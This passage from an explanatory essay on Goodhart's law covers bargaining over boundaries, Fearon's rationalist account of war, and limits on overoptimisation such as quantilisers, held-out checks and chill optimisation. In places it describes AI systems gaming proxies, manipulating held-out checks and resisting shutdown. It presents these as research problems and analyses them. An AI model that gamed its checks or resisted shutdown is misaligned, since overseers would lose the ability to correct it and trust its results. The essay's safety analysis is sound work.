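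1. Does a physical boundary already separate the parties, and is it strong?
2. If not, does a social convention protect one?
3. If not, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before they knew which position each would be in?

If the answer to any of these is yes, each party can withdraw and use what it has on its own side. In the numerical example, a court that prevented both kinds of damage would restore the disagreement point of 60 and 20, and the parties would split the money 70 and 30. The owner of a protected home already knows what living there is like, and so can judge the fallback even if the proposed deal is hard to assess.

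Protection isn't neutral, though, because the court would leave B 10 worse off than the split under mutual threats would. B therefore has a reason to dispute where the boundary lies. Critch presents the proposal as a research idea and gives no formula for settling such disputes. The third question is especially open, because people who didn't know their own positions might still disagree about which boundaries to protect.

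In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit thinks it understates existing research on the boundaries of living systems, including work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Critch replies that his claim concerns economics and game theory, where that research has had little influence. Another commenter, romeostevensit, notes that boundaries usually need holes to be useful. A fence that nothing could cross would stop trade as well as theft, so a theory of fallbacks has to specify which crossings need permission and who can give it.

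The table above uses money as a common measure of gains. John Wentworth says this requires the amounts to be small enough that each extra unit is worth about the same. Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that this condition holds for the negotiations that matter most, such as those in which superintelligent systems decide what to do with the resources of the universe.

*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* argues that people will tend to respect boundaries for the same reason that they cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If a poker player is allowed to pretend to have matched a bet to learn how others react, honest players can move to another table. This works only if they notice the trick and have another table to go to, and countries can't easily leave their neighbours.

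### Nesov's sequence of bargains

Nesov's comment on Critch's essay considers what happens when a boundary doesn't hold. His argument can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Each party can affect what the other gets if a bargain fails.
2. The parties can therefore bargain over how they will treat each other after a failure. They may not even need to communicate, if each can work out what the other would do.
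3. Each bargain has to respect certain boundaries. If the parties can't agree within them, the conflict escalates, and the next bargain relies on tighter and less comfortable ones.
4. This can continue until a party reaches its Goodhart boundary and can no longer assess the value of outcomes.
5. Offers and threats mean something to a party only if it can assess what they would lead to.
6. Beyond that point, there is therefore no further bargain to make with that party.

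Suppose two countries can't agree on trade. The first blockades the second, and they negotiate over lifting the blockade. When those talks fail, the first country invades, and they negotiate over how much territory it will keep. If they still can't agree, it might occupy the whole country and remake its schools, media and customs until the inhabitants can't tell whether their lives are going well. In Nesov's terms, the occupier has moved them into crash space.

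Nesov regards destroying the other party as cutting the sequence short. He orders the steps by how far they override a party's boundaries, and a party that no longer exists can't give up another boundary or make another bargain. The last step leaves the party in existence but removes even its ability to judge what happens to it.

This ordering depends partly on definitions. Killing somebody also violates the boundary of their body, and most people would presumably consider that a worse violation than confusing them. Destruction doesn't have to come late either, since a country with nuclear weapons can threaten it at any stage. Nesov's ordering does not rank outcomes by how good they are.

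In both of Nesov's AI examples, failed alignment and an ideal success, the system ignores all of humanity's boundaries, which is the end of the sequence. But a sufficiently powerful system could do this without first making an offer, so the examples illustrate the end point without supporting the claim that failed bargains lead there.

### Why a better deal can fail

The third and fourth premises hold only if bargains keep failing, but escalation can make agreement easier. In the numerical example, a deal is worth 20 more than no deal before the threats and 100 more afterwards. If A overestimates what it would get without a deal by 30, the parties can't agree before the threats, but they can afterwards. If both parties could foresee the terms a harsher bargain would lead to, they could agree to them at once and avoid the losses along the way.

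In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) examines the same puzzle in war, asking why states fight when both would be better off agreeing on the result without fighting. In his example, two states can divide $100 or go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning everything. War is worth an average of $30 to each, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

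In general, if A wins with probability p and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B, as fractions of what is at stake, both would rather accept any division that gives A between p − c_A and p + c_B than fight. This assumes that neither side likes gambling and that they can divide the stakes. Fearon thinks indivisible stakes are rarely a convincing cause of war, because states can usually compensate each other in other ways.

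Misjudging the prospects can eliminate the range of possible deals. The table uses Fearon's figures and supposes that both sides overestimate their chances equally.

| Chance of winning each side gives itself | War seems worth, to each | Splits that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $30 | A gets between $30 and $70 |
| 65% | $45 | A gets between $45 and $55 |
| 75% | $55 | None |
| 100% | $80 | None |

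At these costs, the two estimates can add up to almost 140% before agreement becomes impossible. But Fearon argues that such errors don't by themselves explain war between rational states. Rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, and they could avoid a costly war by sharing what they know, so the explanation also has to include what stops them from sharing it.

His first answer is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about the forces on both sides. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, since Japan would have gained by exaggerating it.

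States that agree on the odds can still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Suppose both know that the odds are even and that war would cost A $20. War would cost B either $10 or $45, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A can take $60 without any risk of war. If A takes $95, B will accept when its costs are high and fight when they are low, so A averages $62.50 with an even chance of war. A can't rely on B's word that its costs are low, because B would say so even if they were high.

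Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make a warning more believable by mobilising troops, because a less determined state would be reluctant to do so, but mobilising can also increase the risk of war.

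Fearon's second answer is that a state may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. Suppose states A and B dispute $100 this year and another $100 next year, and the winner of a war takes all the remaining money. War costs each side $20. A has a 70% chance of winning this year but only a 30% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = $120 to A and $40 to B, so both would prefer a deal that gave A $125 over the two years. But even if B gives A the whole $100 this year, B can refuse to pay the other $25 next year, because war would then be worth only $10 to A. A can therefore count on only $110 from the deal, so it attacks this year.

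Both mechanisms could explain why one of Nesov's bargains fails, but neither requires anyone to lose the ability to judge outcomes. Fearon's states know what winning is worth to them, though they may be wrong about the odds or about each other. Fighting can also correct their mistakes. *The Causes of War*, an outline for a university lecture, lists the information that war reveals as part of the bargaining process. When fighting corrects mistakes, escalation makes agreement more likely by improving the parties' judgement, whereas Nesov's sequence ends with a party losing the ability to judge outcomes.

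Real conflicts can also skip steps. In one of Fearon's models, a state takes what it wants, and the other must then accept this or fight. States that could gain from striking first have a reason to hide their plans, so the other side may get no chance to bargain before the attack.

### When one party can no longer judge

The fifth premise is too strong if it applies to any outcome that a party can't assess clearly. Suppose a threatened outcome could be worth anywhere between −20 and 40 to A. If A treats every value in that range as equally likely, it expects 10 and will accept any offer worth more than that. If A follows Bewley's inertia rule and treats the threatened outcome as the status quo, it will accept only an offer worth more than 40. The threat still affects A in both cases, but a deal is harder to reach in the second.

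A party can also fear crash space before reaching it. The inhabitants in the example might give up a lot of territory to keep their schools and media, because they could still notice and correct later mistakes. The premise is more plausible once a party has lost its judgement altogether, since it can't tell whether another offer would be an improvement.

Even then, the other party may still be able to judge, and one party's inability can help or harm the other. In the case where only B threatens damage, the two might bargain as if A's valuation were correct. Then, if A doesn't recognise the damage as a loss, B gets 25, less than the 30 it would have got without a threat. If A thinks it would lose 70 from the damage, when it would really lose 40, B gets 60. And if A can't judge what it is receiving, B may be able to get A's consent by offering something worthless. The two can therefore keep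 dealing with each other after A has lost the ability to judge outcomes.

Nesov makes this argument in a short, informal comment, without a model. He says only that escalation will "possibly" continue to the Goodhart boundary, and that it is unclear what happens when agents can no longer assess outcomes. The fifth and sixth premises, which he does not state, are one way to fill that gap.

A model would have to specify:

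- which boundaries each bargain respects, and what it costs each party to cross them;
- what each party knows about the other, and which promises and threats it can commit itself to;
- how escalation changes a party's ability to judge, and whether the party can foresee this;
- how a party chooses between outcomes that it can't rank;
- when one party can destroy the other or skip a step.

It would also need a reason for parties who foresee the later steps to go through them anyway. Otherwise, they would settle at the first bargain, and the later steps would affect its terms without taking place.

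## Limiting optimisation and keeping the ability to judge

Every remedy for overoptimisation depends on someone's judgement. Some rely on past judgements of ordinary actions, while others need someone who can measure every change as it happens. The timing matters because people may lose the ability to judge results partway through optimisation.

### Quantilisers

The most direct remedy is to optimise less. Weak incentives and KL penalties do this, but neither puts a firm limit on the harm. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method that does, called a *quantiliser*. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the trades human traders make. It ranks these actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) contrasts the quantiliser with a system that maximises its trading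 profits even if that crashes the market.

Suppose each action a has a probability P(a) under the trusted distribution and does harm h(a), which is never negative. The quantiliser ignores everything outside the top fraction. The actions inside it have a total probability of q, so raising that total to 1 makes each of them 1/q times as likely. No action's probability can therefore exceed P(a)/q, which means that

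expected harm ≤ sum of h(a) × P(a)/q = (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution.

If the trusted actions cause an average harm of 0.001 and q is 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches 0.1 only if all the harm comes from the top 1% of actions. If harm is unrelated to the proxy score, the expected harm stays at 0.001. A maximiser has no such limit, because the action with the highest score may also be the most harmful.

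A cap on KL divergence doesn't provide this guarantee. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed rewards, a model could make some outputs ten trillion times as likely with a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can't make any action more than 100 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling from a trusted distribution has a similar limit, since picking the best of 100 draws can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely.

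The choice of q is a compromise. The table assumes that true value is the proxy score minus the harm, and that trusted actions have normally distributed scores with mean 0 and variance 1 and an average harm of 0.001 in the same units.

| q | Average proxy score | Highest possible average harm | Guaranteed average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.74 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
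| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

Each row multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less than one unit to the score. A larger q limits the harm, but the quantiliser then rarely finds exceptional plans. If people would think of a brilliant and harmless plan once in a million attempts, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will choose it at most once in 10,000.

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If the trusted actions did an average harm of 0.05, the limit at q = 0.01 would be 5. Showing that a distribution is safe also takes a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one trade in 1,000 causes a crash, somebody would need to examine about 3,000 trades and find none that did. That person must be able to recognise the harm, and harm that takes decades to appear would be missing from the record. Even a good record may be misleading if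 a trade is harmless when one person makes it but not when thousands of copies of an AI system make it at once.

If these conditions hold, nobody has to judge the quantiliser's own results. The limit on expected harm comes from judgements people have already made, so it would still apply if they later lost the ability to judge outcomes.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that hidden benefits weaken the guarantee. Suppose half the trusted actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and half have a hidden harm of 100, so the hidden effects average zero. If the harmful half has the higher proxy scores, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 picks only harmful actions and loses 100 each time. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only copying the trusted distribution exactly offers any guarantee.

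Carey also tested quantilisers on three simple games with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, the true goal was to hop forwards, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards, and a system that maximised it fell over. The quantilisers learned from the human attempts with the best proxy scores, and they got better true scores than the maximiser in all three games. Only one quantiliser, which learned from the top 1% of attempts at the hopping game, did substantially better than a system that imitated all the attempts. In the other two games, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. These included a pinball game, the only one of the three where the theory gave quantilisers a guarantee. Carey notes that a trained system only approximates a quantiliser and sees a limited sample of human behaviour.

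The guarantee weakens over repeated decisions. With q = 0.01, a sequence of ten actions can become up to 100^10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the guarantee is useless against harm that requires all ten. If each decision does its own separate harm, the limits add up, so ten decisions with a limit of 0.1 each have a total limit of 1. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming that the harms are independent.

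LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In a comment thread at Forethought, an AI research organisation, one person replied that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

### Updating the proxy

A quantiliser limits the damage from a flawed proxy without changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose changing the proxy before it does much damage. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the AI system a new proxy or switches the system off. Each new proxy covers two features, the one where an extra unit of resources adds the most true value and the one where it adds the least. The system must keep every other feature constant, so it moves resources from the less valuable use to the more valuable one.

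In the website example, the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement are at 3.74 each and diversity and well-being are at 6 each, for a true value of 19.48. If the first proxy covers revenue and well-being, maximising their sum while holding the other two features constant brings both to 5 and raises true value to 19.74. Doing the same with a second proxy for engagement and diversity raises true value to 20, the highest possible.

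Neth objects that a proxy was needed in the first place because the measurements this requires weren't available. In the website example, the first new proxy already includes community well-being, the hardest feature to measure. The site's operators would also have to know how much each feature contributes to true value in every state the site passes through, and confirm that features outside the current proxy weren't changing. With all this information, they could probably have optimised true value directly.

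A cruder version of the process requires less information. A department head who cannot measure originality may still notice that members now write plenty of papers but have no time to think. Changing the target from papers to something else could then help, and Neth agrees that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent failure. But the proof that the process reaches the best state no longer applies to this version.

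Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of improvement holds only for small steps, so the system must also change the world slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy. If the system could waste resources, for example by destroying a large amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only policy certain to avoid a loss would be to switch it off immediately.

Once people can no longer judge what the features are worth, they have no basis for choosing the next proxy. If they keep the last one, they are optimising a fixed proxy again. If they keep updating it with mistaken judgements, they may direct resources to the wrong features while believing they are correcting the problem.

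### Using several proxies at once

A department could count papers, ask outside readers for ratings and track how often other researchers build on its results. Using several measures helps most when their errors differ. In the normal model where true value and error each have a variance of 1, a score of 4 on one proxy implies an expected true value of 2. If 4 is instead the average of four proxies, the expected true value is 3.2 when their errors are independent, but still 2 when all four have the same error.

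AI reward models sometimes make different errors, as Wang, Du and colleagues found with the two proxies they tested. But training against either proxy made correct answers rarer, so it isn't clear that combining them would have helped.

Neth points out that a set of proxies can still miss features that nobody can measure. If the website's designers maximised the sum of revenue, engagement and diversity, each would reach about 5.77 and true value would be 17.3, compared with 14.1 if they counted only two features. But well-being, which is not in the sum, would still fall to zero.

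Tracking several proxies can also help reveal a problem. If paper counts and outside ratings used to rise together and now move in opposite directions, somebody should investigate. The divergence doesn't show which measure is wrong, though, and there is no such warning if every measure keeps rising while something unmeasured declines.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's own suggestion, *chill optimization*, requires much less measurement. People build the best proxy they can and optimise it as long as true value seems to be rising. If true value starts to fall, they stop, look for a better proxy and try again. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, not how good things are or which feature is responsible for the change.

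In the happiness and beauty example, someone who started with three units of each and stopped as soon as true value fell would end close to the best possible outcome. Stopping later would do more harm, because each further unit of happiness removes more beauty than the last, and stopping doesn't bring the lost beauty back. Neth notes that the method may not improve on the starting point, because true value could fall from the first step.

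It can also be hard to tell why true value is falling. If a department loses funding in the year it introduces a publication target, its research may get worse even though the target is helping. The head would then drop a useful target. New funding could also hide the damage from a bad target, so that the head keeps it. Even people who know they should stop optimising may face legal or institutional obstacles, or have an AI system that resists being switched off.

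To avoid waiting for signs of harm, *Take Goodhart Seriously* recommends stopping optimisation earlier, with a safety margin, or limiting a model's capacity so that it can't optimise past a certain point. But the recommendation rests on the claim that nobody can locate the point where harm begins. If so, nobody can tell how large the margin should be. The early-stopping rule by Karwowski and colleagues specifies when to stop, but only given a limit on how far the proxy's direction can differ from that of true value.

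Chill optimisation fails if people lose their sense of whether things are improving. If they know they have lost it, they can still stop by changing the rule to "continue only while we can tell that things are getting better". This resembles Bewley's inertia rule and has the same drawback, which is that it gives up improvements nobody can recognise. But people who haven't noticed the loss will carry on. The holidaymakers who judged their days by their step counters, for example, would have reported that things were going well.

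### Checks that the optimiser hasn't seen

Machine-learning developers often hold back some data during training and use it to test the finished model. A model that has merely memorised its training data will do badly on the test. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* applies this idea to plans. Designers describe what they want in many overlapping ways, give the AI system only some of these descriptions as its goal, and use the rest to check its plan.

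For example, the goal might be hot coffee on the user's desk within five minutes. The held-out checks, which the system does not optimise for, might be that the house stays quiet, that the number of people in it stays the same and that the coffee comes from the cupboard. A plan that passes these checks is probably an ordinary way to make coffee. If a plan fails them, the designers should rewrite the goal before anyone carries out the plan.

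Reusing the checks weakens them. Suppose a harmful plan has a 10% chance of passing. If the designers keep rewriting the goal and test 20 harmful plans, the chance that at least one passes is 88%, assuming the results are independent. Rewriting the goal until a plan passes would select for passing the checks, which makes the checks part of the proxy.

The method also fails if the planner knows that a check is coming, since it can look for plans that pass without being good. To prevent this, the proposal is to give the agent a conditional goal of carrying out the task if the designers specified it correctly and shutting down otherwise. The agent tests the specification by working out what plan it would make if it knew nothing about the held-out checks. If the agent could still manipulate the test, the designers could assign a higher utility to shutting down, so that it would manipulate the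 test to favour shutdown.

It is unclear whether anyone could build such an agent. The planner inside the test must not learn that it is in a test, and the agent must treat the result as a fact to discover rather than something to influence. The proposal compares the agent to a patient who has no reason to tamper with a medical test because they need the true result. One commenter replies that a patient wants to get well, whereas an AI system would find the true result useful only if it already had the right goal.

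Another commenter argues that the checks would also reject clever solutions that the designers would have liked. For instance, checking that the coffee comes from the cupboard would rule out buying better coffee next door. The reply is that designers should include only conditions they actually want. This reduces the problem but makes the list harder to write.

Designers need good judgement to write held-out checks, but nobody has to judge the final outcome as a whole to use them. The checks could therefore give a warning before anyone crosses the Goodhart boundary. For example, a department could check whether researchers in neighbouring fields can still explain why its papers matter, and stop optimising if they can't. Beyond the boundary, passing the checks may mean very little, because the designers chose them for familiar situations.

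### Agreements that wait for more information

Contracts have the same weakness as proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that contracts routinely fail to cover every situation, because people make mistakes, can't enforce some terms, or find it too much work to think through and write down every case. One response is to leave the price open until the parties know more.

This can completely solve the takeover problem, in which only the owner knows the company's value to her, v, and it would be worth 1.5v to the buyer. Instead of offering a fixed price, the buyer promises to pay 1.25v once the results of the oil exploration are public. The owner and the buyer each gain 0.25v whatever v turns out to be, so they always trade, and the buyer doesn't have to judge the company before buying it. If v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, each gains 12.5 on average.

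However, both sides must eventually be able to agree on v. If they base the payment on something easier to observe, such as the first year's revenue, that revenue becomes a new proxy, and the owner has a reason to raise it at the expense of everything else.

Dividing a deal into stages limits what a party can lose before it finds out that something is wrong, even if its judgement is weak. Suppose a client pays 100 for a project in ten equal instalments, and a dishonest supplier delivers worthless work. A client who recognises this after the first stage and stops paying loses only 10. If the client has a 50% chance of recognising bad work at each stage, the expected loss is about 20. With a 10% chance, it is about 65. A client who can never recognise bad work loses the full 100, so the stages give no protection.

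An independent assessor can judge work for a party that can't judge it alone. Suppose a piece of research is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing to a client, and costs 6. Without advice, the client shouldn't buy it. A perfect assessor would let the client buy only good work, for an average gain of 2 before the assessor's fee. An assessor who is right 80% of the time would bring an average gain of 1, and one who is right 60% of the time would bring none.

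The client also needs a way to check how often the assessor is right. Test cases with known answers can help, but only for work that resembles those cases. The assessor's approval can become a proxy, as human approval did in the disputed experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

Liability, which kept customers in the market in the experiments on credence goods, works only as far as somebody can prove failures. If courts detect only one failure in four, a supplier who causes a loss of 100 should owe 400 in each proven case, so that the expected payment equals the loss. Smaller chances of detection require larger payments, which the supplier may be unable to afford. Liability can also cover particular harms, such as a death or a lost deposit, even when nobody can say whether the outcome was good overall. Suppliers would then have a reason to avoid those harms but not the ones harder to prove.

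### When nobody can ever judge the result

Contingent payments, assessors and liability depend on somebody eventually reaching a verdict. If nobody ever can, the parties have to rely on terms they could judge when they made the agreement. They can limit which actions are allowed, as a quantiliser does, or set a boundary that neither may cross. They can also make a change expire on a fixed date unless somebody shows it has been an improvement.

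In the earlier example, the present situation is worth 10, and a change has a 5% chance of being worth 100 but is otherwise worth nothing. If nobody can judge the result, letting the change expire restores the 10, while keeping it is worth only 5 on average. But if the change had a 50% chance of being worth 100, automatic expiry would lose 40 on average. The parties therefore need some idea of the odds before they start, and if they can't tell which default is better, they may not want to try the change at all.

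Expiry also works only if the old situation can still be restored. An occupied country can't easily recover schools and customs that its occupier dismantled a generation ago. If the change affected the evaluators, they may not want to go back. The woman who turned off her guilt would probably refuse to turn it on again, so before turning it off she would have to set a timer that she couldn't cancel.

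The same is true of collective decisions. Suppose a country where each citizen can divide into a million copies tries giving every copy a vote. The trial would have to end automatically, because if its renewal were put to a vote, anyone who had divided could cast a million votes to continue it.
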